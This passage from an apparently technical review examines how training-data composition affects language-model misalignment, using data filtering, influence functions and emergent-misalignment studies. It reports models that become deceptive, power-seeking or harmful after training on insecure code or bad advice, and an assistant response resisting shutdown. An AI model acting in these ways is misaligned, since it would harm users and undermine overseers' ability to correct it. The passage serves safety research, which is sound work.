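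However, simple diminishing returns do not explain the results for timing. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in a short final stage, using 500 million synthetic tokens, about a tenth of the amount in the main experiment. Misaligned choices rose to 74% with one set of documents and fell to 1% with the other. The web text was the same, so it had not already raised misaligned choices to their limit. The smaller amount had a larger effect in both directions, so an effect per unit of weight is meaningless unless we specify when the data appear.

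Some asymmetry remains even at the end of training. On the liability scale, which expresses a rate as a distance from a threshold, the final-stage documents shifted the models by 0.76 standard deviations towards misalignment or 2.23 away from it.

The filter provides a better test of additivity, because the researchers combined it with the aligned-AI documents. Filtering alone lowered the rate on article questions by 13.8 points, and the documents alone lowered it by 35.5. Subtracting both from the control's 44.7% gives −4.6%, which is impossible. On the liability scale, the two shifts are 0.37 and 1.20 standard deviations, and adding them predicts a rate of 4.5%, compared with the observed 4.2%.

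The same calculation works when the documents appear only in midtraining, where it predicts 2.7% and the rate was 2.3%. It is less accurate for the textbook questions in the main experiment, where it predicts 1.9% and the rate was 4.0%. It fails for documents in the final stage, where it predicts 0.3% on the article questions but the filtered model scored 2.8%, worse than the unfiltered model's 0.9%. Effects on this trait are thus closer to additive on the liability scale than in percentage points, but a developer could not rely on the conversion at every stage of training.

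### What survived fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues then put all the models through the same supervised fine-tuning, on about 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference tuning, on about 260,000 pairs of answers. The last column of the table gives the results when the prompt describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model trained with aligned-AI documents throughout still had a much lower rate than the control, 9% against 34%. Further training on about 730 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions left the models' rates roughly unchanged.

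The model that saw misaligned-AI documents throughout pretraining was worse than the control before fine-tuning but finished at 21%, well below the control. A developer who added up the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning would have expected it to finish above the control. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for fine-tuning to target. When the misaligned-AI documents came only at the end of pretraining, the harm persisted, at a rate of 43%.

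Fine-tuning barely changed the rate for the model trained on aligned-AI documents throughout, but raised it from 1% to 9% for the one trained on them at the end. One possible reason is that the safety examples in the fine-tuning data mostly concern misuse and toxicity, while the test concerns deception and power-seeking. The models trained on aligned-AI documents in otherwise unfiltered data also averaged 2 to 4 points below the control across seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

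### How much bad data causes emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning data on one topic can change behaviour on many others. Jan Betley and colleagues found an extreme case in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. The effect depends on the requests as well as the code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, recounts that it did not appear in the original tests when the requests said that the insecure code was for teaching.

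In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Control models trained on good advice stayed aligned. To measure the effect of dose, the researchers kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of incorrect answers. The trait they measured is the share of malicious answers to 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

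With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were incorrect. With insecure code, only mild misalignment appeared, and only once 75% of the data was insecure. Below these thresholds the misalignment score was zero, so a developer who tested a small share of flawed data and extrapolated linearly would have predicted no misalignment at any share.

The models were already changing internally below the threshold. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, and found one that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data and kept rising as that share increased.

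The liability model predicts this pattern, and the feature might even measure liability. But the researchers chose the feature because it was tied to misalignment in models like these. A stronger test would check whether misbehaviour begins at the same level of activity for code, health advice and subjects not used to find the feature.

### The same data can show a threshold or a plateau

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, using three different seeds for most mixtures. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. If the effect had grown in proportion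 to the share of insecure code, the second figure would have been about 100%.

| Harmful data | Mixed with | Questions | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice (Wang and colleagues) | Correct health advice | Ordinary | Misalignment appears by 25% |
| Insecure code (Wang and colleagues) | Secure code | Ordinary | Mild misalignment by 75% |
| Insecure code (Dubiński and colleagues) | Helpful conversations | Ordinary | Under 0.4% at doses up to 90% |
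| Insecure code (Dubiński and colleagues) | Helpful conversations | With a coding-style instruction | 22.3% at a dose of 20%, 25.0% at 90% |

Results on the plain questions suggest a threshold above 90%, while results from the same models on the coding-style questions show a steep rise followed by a plateau. Adding harmless data had mainly taught the models when to misbehave. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

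The choice of harmless data may also explain why insecure code had more effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment. They mixed it with secure code, so whether a prompt was a programming task did not predict whether the answer was insecure. When the harmless data are ordinary conversations, a model can learn to misbehave only on programming tasks. The same problem arises in the additive equation, where the effect of adding one group depends on which other groups lose weight.

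The overall rate of misaligned answers under the coding-style instruction rose steadily with the dose, but on some individual questions it peaked at an intermediate dose and then fell. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three doses, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. A linear prediction would therefore be wrong for those questions, even if the developer measured the slope accurately.

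The thresholds vary between studies, so a developer cannot simply look them up. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, with three seeds at each of five doses. For health, finance and legal advice, they found a noticeable effect on alignment only when more than 75% of the answers were incorrect, and for code they found none. The paper's discussion is inconsistent with this, describing serious harm from 10–25% bad data, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, their results for health advice differ greatly from a threshold of 25% for the same model.

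Other models differ even more. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently, and that larger models were more susceptible. Stopping training early prevented misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated conversations reduced misalignment only slightly in its models, and that the subject of the harmful data mattered far more. Examples within a dataset also differ in influence, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that the worst ones vary from model to model.

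Even a correct forecast of the overall rate of misbehaviour may not tell a developer what kind to expect, which may be what they most need to know. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

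### Reversing the damage

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, 140 examples in total, and only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. Training on good health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. If effects were additive and independent of order, undoing the harm would have taken an amount of good data comparable to the 6,000 bad examples.

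But ordinary questions may not reveal all of a model's misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained their misaligned models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, and the models could still misbehave when prompts resembled the original coding data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) alternated harmful and harmless fine-tuning and concluded that both misalignment and recovery are brittle and depend on the data distribution.

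When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became misaligned, including the one whose pretraining data included documents about aligned AI. No pretraining condition was consistently more resistant than the others. The documents about aligned AI had changed the model's default behaviour, but not how strongly it responded to later harmful data.

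### Filtering out knowledge and filtering out dispositions

Developers also remove data to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Tice and colleagues later built their control from the unfiltered model in that study, so the two teams filtered similar pretraining data for models of the same size.

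The strongest filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biological terms. It removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. The trait was accuracy on questions about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Because the answer to a multiple-choice question can sometimes be guessed from its wording, the researchers also used a version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline.

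Tice and colleagues' filter flagged a similar share of pretraining documents, 9.3%, but misaligned choices fell only from 45% to 31%. After fine-tuning, the difference from the control was 6 percentage points.

Later training also had very different effects. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed, and the models resisted relearning it. In contrast, training on 500 million tokens about aligned AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 1%. The comparison is rough because the biology fine-tuning used a learning rate about a tenth as high, so each training step changed the model less.

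Adding text also had opposite results for dispositions and knowledge. Adding good examples improved dispositions much more than filtering out bad ones did. For knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents with false biology and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough about the subject from them to guess better.

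These differences may arise because knowledge depends on fewer documents than dispositions do. The two experiments cannot establish this, because their filters removed similar shares of the data. O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing too much rather than too little, so the documents that mattered may have made up far less than 8.4% of the data. To find out, researchers would have to remove the flagged documents gradually, for both knowledge and dispositions, and compare how much each changes at each step.

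In Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, models learned almost nothing about facts that appeared less often than some threshold frequency. If real facts behave the same way, a filter can keep a model from learning a fact without removing every mention of it, as long as the remaining mentions fall below the threshold.

There is more direct evidence for another difference, which is that other text can replace what the filter removes more easily for dispositions than for knowledge. A model can learn a fact about a virus only from text that states or implies it, but it can pick up misaligned dispositions from insecure code or bad advice about car repairs, which a filter for text about AI would mostly leave in place. Even for knowledge, though, the filtered models could answer biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering would offer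 less protection if a model could search the web.

Anthropic and other large developers have also said they filter pretraining data for harmful content. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the results, so those filters are hard to use to test a prediction.

### Toxic text that made models easier to detoxify

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested whether filtering out toxic text makes a model less toxic. The researchers trained a billion-parameter version of Olmo twice, with different seeds, at each dose of toxic text from the forum 4chan. Besides running the recognition tests described earlier, they scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

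As expected, the toxicity of the models' output rose with the share of toxic training data, up to 20%. On one set of prompts, the toxicity score was 41.4 with no toxic data and 49.5 with 10% toxic posts. The order reversed when the researchers applied steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept while it writes. With weak steering, the clean model scored 36.3 and the model trained on 10% toxic posts scored 16.3. This is probably because models trained on toxic posts represented toxicity more distinctly, so steering could target it with less effect on everything else.

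Preference tuning gave similar results.

| Share of toxic pretraining data | Toxicity after preference tuning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 |
| 5% | 33.9 |
| 10% | 27.5 |
| 15% | 26.9 |
| 20% | 29.3 |

A straight line through the scores at doses of 0% and 10% predicts a score of 16 at 20%, but the actual score was 29. Supervised fine-tuning produced a curve of the same shape, although all its scores were within 2 points of each other.

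The sign of the effect thus depends on whether a developer measures toxicity before or after the later stages of training. Rescaling the trait cannot remove this interaction between data and training method, because a change of scale cannot turn a rise into a fall. This result also makes the similar reversal in Tice and colleagues' experiment more credible, though neither result shows that adding bad data is safe in general. The 4chan models were small, and their base versions were more toxic, which matters if anyone can download and use them without the later training.

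### A small change to the reinforcement learning data

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI changed the reinforcement learning data instead, replacing 5% of a standard training mix with synthetic conversations that reward beneficial traits. The fifteen traits include truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and the conversations' settings range from medicine to engineering. The control model received the same amount of training on the standard mix alone.

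On new conversations testing seven of the trained traits, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The researchers also ran 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice that they had not trained on. The new model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found 30 statistically significant improvements and 3 statistically significant declines. If the additive equation held for every mixture, a 5% change could not have moved any score by more than 5 points.

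Overlap between the training and test topics does not seem to explain the gains. When the researchers limited the 5% to conversations about health, the model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. When they excluded conversations about health and science, it still improved on 10 tests of health and mental health.

Lande's equation describes such side effects as correlated responses. The OpenAI team had data from earlier models, across which the score for beneficial traits had an average correlation of 0.25 with the other alignment tests. If all the tests had similar spreads, and if changing the data moved the scores together as closely as they varied across those models, a 20-point gain on the trained traits would have raised the other scores by about 5 points. The actual gain was nearly twice that. The calculation is crude,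 since the earlier models differed in much more than their data, but it illustrates why correlations between existing models are a poor substitute for an experiment.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tried only one dose, so their results cannot show whether 10% would have twice the effect of 5%. They also tested whether the improvement would survive fine-tuning on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, and the model with beneficial-trait training lost less of its alignment than the control did. Tice and colleagues found no such protection from aligned-AI documents in pretraining. The two experiments differ in the model, the training method and the stage at which the good data appeared, and the OpenAI team writes that the source of the extra resistance still needs to be isolated.

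## Attribution to individual training examples

No developer can retrain a model several hundred thousand times, leaving out a different example each time. Influence functions instead estimate each example's effect from a single trained model. They use gradients, which measure how fast a quantity changes as each of the model's parameters changes. If these estimates were accurate, a developer could forecast the effect of reweighting any set of examples by adding up the estimates for that set, without retraining.

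### Deriving the influence function

Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise a weighted sum of the examples' losses, where example m has loss ℓₘ and weight wₘ. At the minimum, the weighted gradients sum to zero. Suppose the weight of example m increases by a small amount ε.

1. The gradients no longer cancel, because example m contributes an extra ε∇ℓₘ.
2. The parameters shift by some amount Δθ until the gradients cancel again. To a first approximation, the shift changes the total gradient by HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Setting HΔθ + ε∇ℓₘ to zero gives Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓₘ.
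3. The shift changes the trait φ by ∇φᵀΔθ, the trait's own gradient multiplied by the shift.

Dividing by ε gives the influence of example m on the trait:

dφ/dwₘ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

This is the effect a from the additive equation, for a data group that contains one example.

A model with a single parameter shows both the method and its main weakness. Suppose θ is a guess at a number, the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss is half the squared error. The best guess is the mean, 4. Each example adds 1 to the second derivative, so H is 4, and the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10, or −6. If the trait is the guess itself, the influence of that example is 6/4, or 1.5. Removing it should therefore lower the guess to 2.5, but the mean of the other three numbers is 2. The formula underestimates the change because it keeps H at 4, although removing the example reduces H to 3.

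### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The Hessian measures curvature, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. The same extra gradient moves the parameters much further in a flat direction than in a steep one, and multiplying by the inverse Hessian accounts for this difference. But the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has 49 quintillion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert.

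EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) makes the calculation feasible. It ignores curvature that links different layers of the network. Within a layer, it assumes that the curvature for two weights is the product of two quantities, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. The matrices describing the inputs and the output gradients have only 17 million entries each. The eigenvalue correction then re-estimates the curvature along each of the main directions that these matrices define. A method that needs less computation leaves out curvature and checks whether the example's gradient points the same way as the trait's.

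In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest in earlier work was a vision model with 300 million. In one test, they looked for the pretraining passages that most increased the likelihood of a response in which an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages only shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a lonely ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

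These scores estimate the result of full retraining less closely than the derivation suggests. Neural networks rarely reach a minimum of the loss, and researchers have to add a constant to the curvature to make the Hessian invertible. The scores therefore approximate a more local change, called the proximal Bregman response function. This function starts from the finished model, changes the weight of an example, and penalises large movements away from the model's existing outputs and parameters. Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points* summarises a study in which differences between this local change and retraining accounted for most of the error, while errors in the calculation itself were orders of magnitude smaller. Grosse and colleagues therefore expected influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a model during training.

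### What retraining has to show

The most convincing check is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and see whether the trait falls further than it does after removing the same number at random. Without the random comparison, a fall could come from having less data. Removing the lowest-scoring examples should have the opposite effect. Researchers also need to train with several seeds and test on questions they did not use to calculate the scores.

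Passing this check shows that the ranking contains information. A forecast also requires the predicted sizes to be right, which neither this check nor a high linear datamodeling score shows.

### How influence is distributed

Grosse and colleagues found that influence scores roughly follow a power law at the high end, so very large scores are much more common than under a bell curve. Anthropic, where most of the team worked, describes the influence as diffuse, even though a small fraction of the data accounts for most of it. Typical answers did not come from memorising a handful of passages.

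In the earlier example of 1,000 data groups, the effects followed a bell curve, so small cuts achieved little. Small cuts would achieve more if the effects had a heavier tail and the scores identified the right examples. But errors in the scores can widen their distribution or create a heavy tail, so retraining experiments are needed to tell whether the distribution reflects the true effects.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, published by EleutherAI in September 2026, reports the most thorough experiments of this kind on misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions on other subjects, ten times each, and had a second model grade the answers from 0 to 9, with scores below 3 counted as misaligned. The original model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time, but after fine-tuning about 45%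 of its answers were misaligned.

A rate of misaligned answers has no usable gradient, because each answer is either above or below the cutoff. The researchers instead sampled answers from the misaligned model and weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its grade and the average grade for the same question. The combined gradient points towards misalignment rather than towards features that all the answers share, such as being written in English.

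After the examples were scored with EK-FAC, different fifths of the data were removed and models were retrained on the rest. Each filtered dataset was used for 12 training runs, covering four random initialisations and three orderings of the data.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

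The ranking contains information, since removing the same amount of bad advice can lower the rate by 5 points or raise it by nearly 10, depending on which examples are removed. Repeating the remaining examples to restore the original amount of training made almost no difference, and neither did calculating the scores from only half of the test questions.

To check the middle of the ranking, the researchers divided it into tenths and trained a separate set of models on each. The rate fell across the whole ranking, though unevenly. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points higher and the least influential tenth a rate about 20 points lower. Influence on the rate is therefore spread across the data rather than confined to a few examples.

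These results are for groups of hundreds of examples, and retraining could hardly measure the effect of a single example. Removing the top 1,180 examples lowered misalignment by 5 points, an average of about 0.004 points per example. At the noise level of the Greek fine-tuning study, detecting an effect that small would take more than 20 million runs per arm.

### Whether misalignment from bad advice is polygenic

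The gradient across the tenths supports the view that the behaviour is polygenic, because examples throughout the dataset contribute to it by varying amounts. Removing a random fifth of the data did no harm, which is also consistent with this view, since the additive equation predicts no change from a random cut.

The misalignment cannot be the sum of separate contributions from all 5,900 training examples, because training on a random 5% of them (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. A well-chosen 5% reached a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size gave only 20%. The top 1% (59 examples) recovered most of the effect when repeated enough to match the original number of training steps.

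The removal experiments allow a more exact check of the additive equation. If it held for every mixture, the 5-point fall would imply a rate of about 65% after training on the most influential fifth alone, and the 10-point rise would imply about 5% after training on the least influential fifth alone. The results for the tenths are compatible with the 65% figure. The 5% figure is much too low, because training on even the least influential tenth gave a rate of roughly 25%. The same calculation on the liability scale gives 13%, which is closer but still too low.

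Mild examples thus dilute the effect of stronger ones when the model is trained on both, but cause considerable misalignment when it is trained on them alone. Because examples interact in this way, an influence score describes an example's effect in the presence of the rest of the data. Most of the dataset is redundant, and an example that has little effect among 5,900 may have a large effect among 300.

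Part of the gradient may reflect how well each example teaches the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. One of the lowest-scoring examples recommends a beginner's course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. One of the highest-scoring recommends a certificate in typewriting to a paralegal who wants to move into technology. Influential answers tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but choosing examples by these qualities worked less well than choosing them by score.

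An example's harmfulness is also an imperfect guide to its effect on misalignment. Removing the fifth of the examples that the safety classifier WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate of misalignment. In another experiment, where half of the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly and EK-FAC made noticeably more mistakes. Filtering by EK-FAC still reduced misalignment slightly more, because the bad examples it removed, though fewer, had a larger effect.

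### Using one model's scores for another

Developers would save a lot of computation if they could score the data with a small model and use the results for a large one. The EleutherAI researchers tried exchanging scores among Olmo, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Every model became misaligned when trained on the bad advice, but the most influential examples differed from model to model. On a similar set of bad car advice, the rank correlations between most pairs of models were 0.3 to 0.6. On career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Correlations between two training runs of the same model were much higher, at 0.75 to 0.85.

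When Olmo was retrained using scores borrowed from other models, the effect was usually still in the right direction, but the gap between removing the most and the least influential examples was smaller than with Olmo's own scores. Scores did not consistently transfer better within a model family than between families, and good transfer from one model to another did not guarantee good transfer in reverse. The assumption that a small model ranks the options correctly is much less safe for single examples than for the few broad domains in a mixture law.

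### Filtering real fine-tuning data

In the bad-advice datasets, every example is harmful. Developers more often face a large, ordinary dataset that has an unwanted side effect. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied such a case in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). During preference tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 learned to comply with harmful requests that it had previously refused, if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

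Their method compares patterns of internal activity and requires no gradients. They averaged the difference in activity between complying and refusing over 150 such requests to get a single direction, called a probe. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they then measured whether the difference in activity between the preferred and rejected answers pointed the same way. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused.

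| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of the top-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove answers from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Removing 8% of the data eliminated well over half of the behaviour, without lowering performance on tests of mathematics, instruction-following or excessive refusal. The probe did better than a gradient method and a language-model judge at this size of cut, although both did better than the probe at the smallest cut. Running the probe on the full dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for the judge. The largest reduction came from removing whole sources, so a developer may not need to rank individual examples if some sources are much worse than others.

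*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with influence functions. It replaces the gradient of a model's answers with the gradient of its internal activity along a chosen direction, such as one associated with an "evil" persona. This makes the influence scores depend less on incidental words in the test questions. On four datasets that were half harmful and half benign, filtering by these scores worked better than filtering by ordinary influence functions. For insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training on the most influential part gave a score about ten times higher.

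They also tried OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the safest 5%, chosen with a simple probe, gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score. The reduction in the evil score is proportionally large, but the score was already very low, and some of the reduction may come from training on less data. The probe was 20 times faster than influence functions, but it sometimes failed completely when the training data were unlike the test questions, as with faulty mathematics.

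Rosser and Lee's results are much less encouraging. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 25,000 ordinary examples and picked seven resulting behaviours, including bold formatting, a liberal lean, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the top 10% or 25% of examples as ranked by EK-FAC, probes or a language-model judge. Only refusal of harmful requests consistently fell further than it did when examples were removed at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples mentioned valid feelings or concerns, but removing 10% of the data did not make the model tell users any less often that their feelings are valid. Removing bold type from every training example did not reduce the model's use of it either.

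The same methods did work on a test case where the harmful examples were known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed half of the combined set.

| Method for choosing the 6,000 examples to remove | Share that was risky advice | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
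| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similar internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

Here influence functions did little better than chance, but in the bad-advice study they beat a harmfulness classifier. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues) also reports that standard influence functions are ineffective at finding the training records that make a model toxic. It proposes scoring individual tokens instead. The judge has an advantage when harmful and harmless examples are easy to tell apart, so its success may not carry over to subtler data.

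The breeder's equation helps to explain why filtering failed for the ordinary behaviours. The probe and the judge were accurate on the test case, so the failures elsewhere plausibly came from a small spread in the examples' effects. Training on coding problems alone still brought out most of the behaviours, though not refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant-like character during midtraining, and that almost any fine-tuning data would elicit it. The same explanation could apply to the failed attempt to remove sycophancy from Olmo 3, although saturation is another possible cause.

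This would be an unusual polygenic trait. Many examples contribute, but they are interchangeable, and the behaviour appears only once their total passes a threshold.

### Why summed influences misstate group effects

Influence scores are additive by construction, so a group's influence is usually estimated by summing its members' scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested such sums on five datasets using logistic regression, a classifier simple enough to retrain many times. For each dataset they removed 1,700 different groups, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and chose most of them to contain similar or highly influential examples. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, but the sums usually underestimated the effects, often by a wide margin.

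In the single-parameter example, where the trait is a simple average, removing a fraction α of the data changes the trait by 1/(1 − α) times the predicted amount. Removing any quarter of the data, for instance, has an effect one third larger than predicted. This factor is the same for all groups of a given size, so the predictions rank those groups correctly despite underestimating their effects.

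Adding up the scores of individual examples is also unreliable when the examples are similar. A model that has learned from 50 near-copies of a text will hardly change if it loses one, so each copy has a low score, but it may change a lot if it loses all 50. A developer who relies on sums will therefore tend to underestimate the effect of removing a group of similar texts. They will also tend to overestimate the effect of adding such a group, because two near-copies may each look valuable even though adding both achieves little more than adding one.

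Koh and colleagues estimated magnitudes much more accurately by recalculating the Hessian without the removed group. In the example above, this replaces 4 with 3 and gives the exact answer. However, the method requires computing a new inverse Hessian for every group. They also proved that the high correlations need not hold in general. This matters for neural networks, which are far less regular than logistic regression.

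Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second-order term for pairs of examples. In the notation used here, their estimate is

Δφ ≈ Σᵢ aᵢΔwᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ κᵢⱼΔwᵢΔwⱼ

The first sum is the usual one. Each κᵢⱼ measures whether examples i and j shift the parameters in directions that affect the trait similarly. It equals uᵢᵀH_φuⱼ, where uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ and H_φ is the matrix of second derivatives of the trait.

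Suppose the trait is a loss, adding either of two identical examples lowers it by 1.0 to first order, and every κ is 0.4. Adding one example then changes the loss by −1.0 + 0.2, or −0.8. Adding both changes it by −2.0 + 0.8, or −1.2, so the second copy lowers the loss by 0.4, half as much as the first. Summing the first-order effects would have predicted a fall of 2.0.

Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and small model by removing groups of similar examples and retraining. The ordinary sum ranked the groups well in some cases and almost at random in others. Adding the pairwise term raised the rank correlation in all six, by as much as 0.67. They then used the estimate to choose 5% of 270,000 examples to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

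| Selection method | Average over seven tests | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Ordinary influence | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Influence with pairwise term | 66.9 | 52.7 |

Choosing examples by ordinary influence did worse than choosing them at random, probably because it picked many examples that were valuable for the same reason. The tests measured ability, but redundancy could be just as harmful when a developer is choosing examples of honest or cautious behaviour. A list of the top-scoring examples is a poor basis for a dataset unless the developer also checks how much the examples overlap.

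Opposing effects can also cancel in a sum, as in the merged data groups discussed earlier. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, therefore split each group into clusters of examples with similar gradients. Adding up the clusters' contributions would give the original sum, so they rescale each contribution separately to account for how removing the group changes the curvature.

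For a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish, with 30% of the training data removed, using two clusters raised the share of variance explained from 0.891 to 0.945. For a larger image classifier, the share rose from 0.965 to 0.975. The rankings were already accurate, so most of the improvement was in the predicted magnitudes, which a forecast needs. But the researchers compared their predictions with the local change described earlier, not with full retraining. They also removed random groups of examples from the training data of small image models, and the effect of that is easier to predict than the effect of removing a coherent source from a language model's training data.

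The pairwise term corrects for curvature in the trait, while the clustering method corrects for changes in the curvature of the training loss. Neither would predict a threshold like the one for learning biographies, because both use only information from the neighbourhood of the trained model.

### Testing influence functions on language models

Two studies from late 2026 tested influence functions by filtering a language model's pretraining data and retraining the model from scratch. Both used grammar as the test case because researchers can define a grammatical rule precisely and search a corpus for examples of it.

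Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, asked which sentences help a model learn a grammatical rule without directly demonstrating it. They trained models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, they set aside the sentences that directly demonstrate it and ranked the rest by influence. They then removed the top 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained. Accuracy on new test sentences fell further than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. The extra fall occurred for all 15 phenomena and in all five starting models.

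The effects were also specific. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on another by a median of 0.3. The effect on the other phenomenon was somewhat larger when the two were related, such as two kinds of agreement. In terms of Lande's equation, the correlated responses were small. Side effects on alignment-relevant traits may be larger, since training against false answers also changed risky dispositions.

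Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in *Under the Influence*. They trained a second model after removing every sentence that their filters linked to a grammatical phenomenon or a fact. They then kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. If influence functions work, these sentences should rank near the top for the first model.

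| What the model learned | Highest share of the ten top-ranked sentences that were relevant |
|---|---|
| "There are few", but not "there are all" | 86% |
| Order of words in certain questions | 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", but not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

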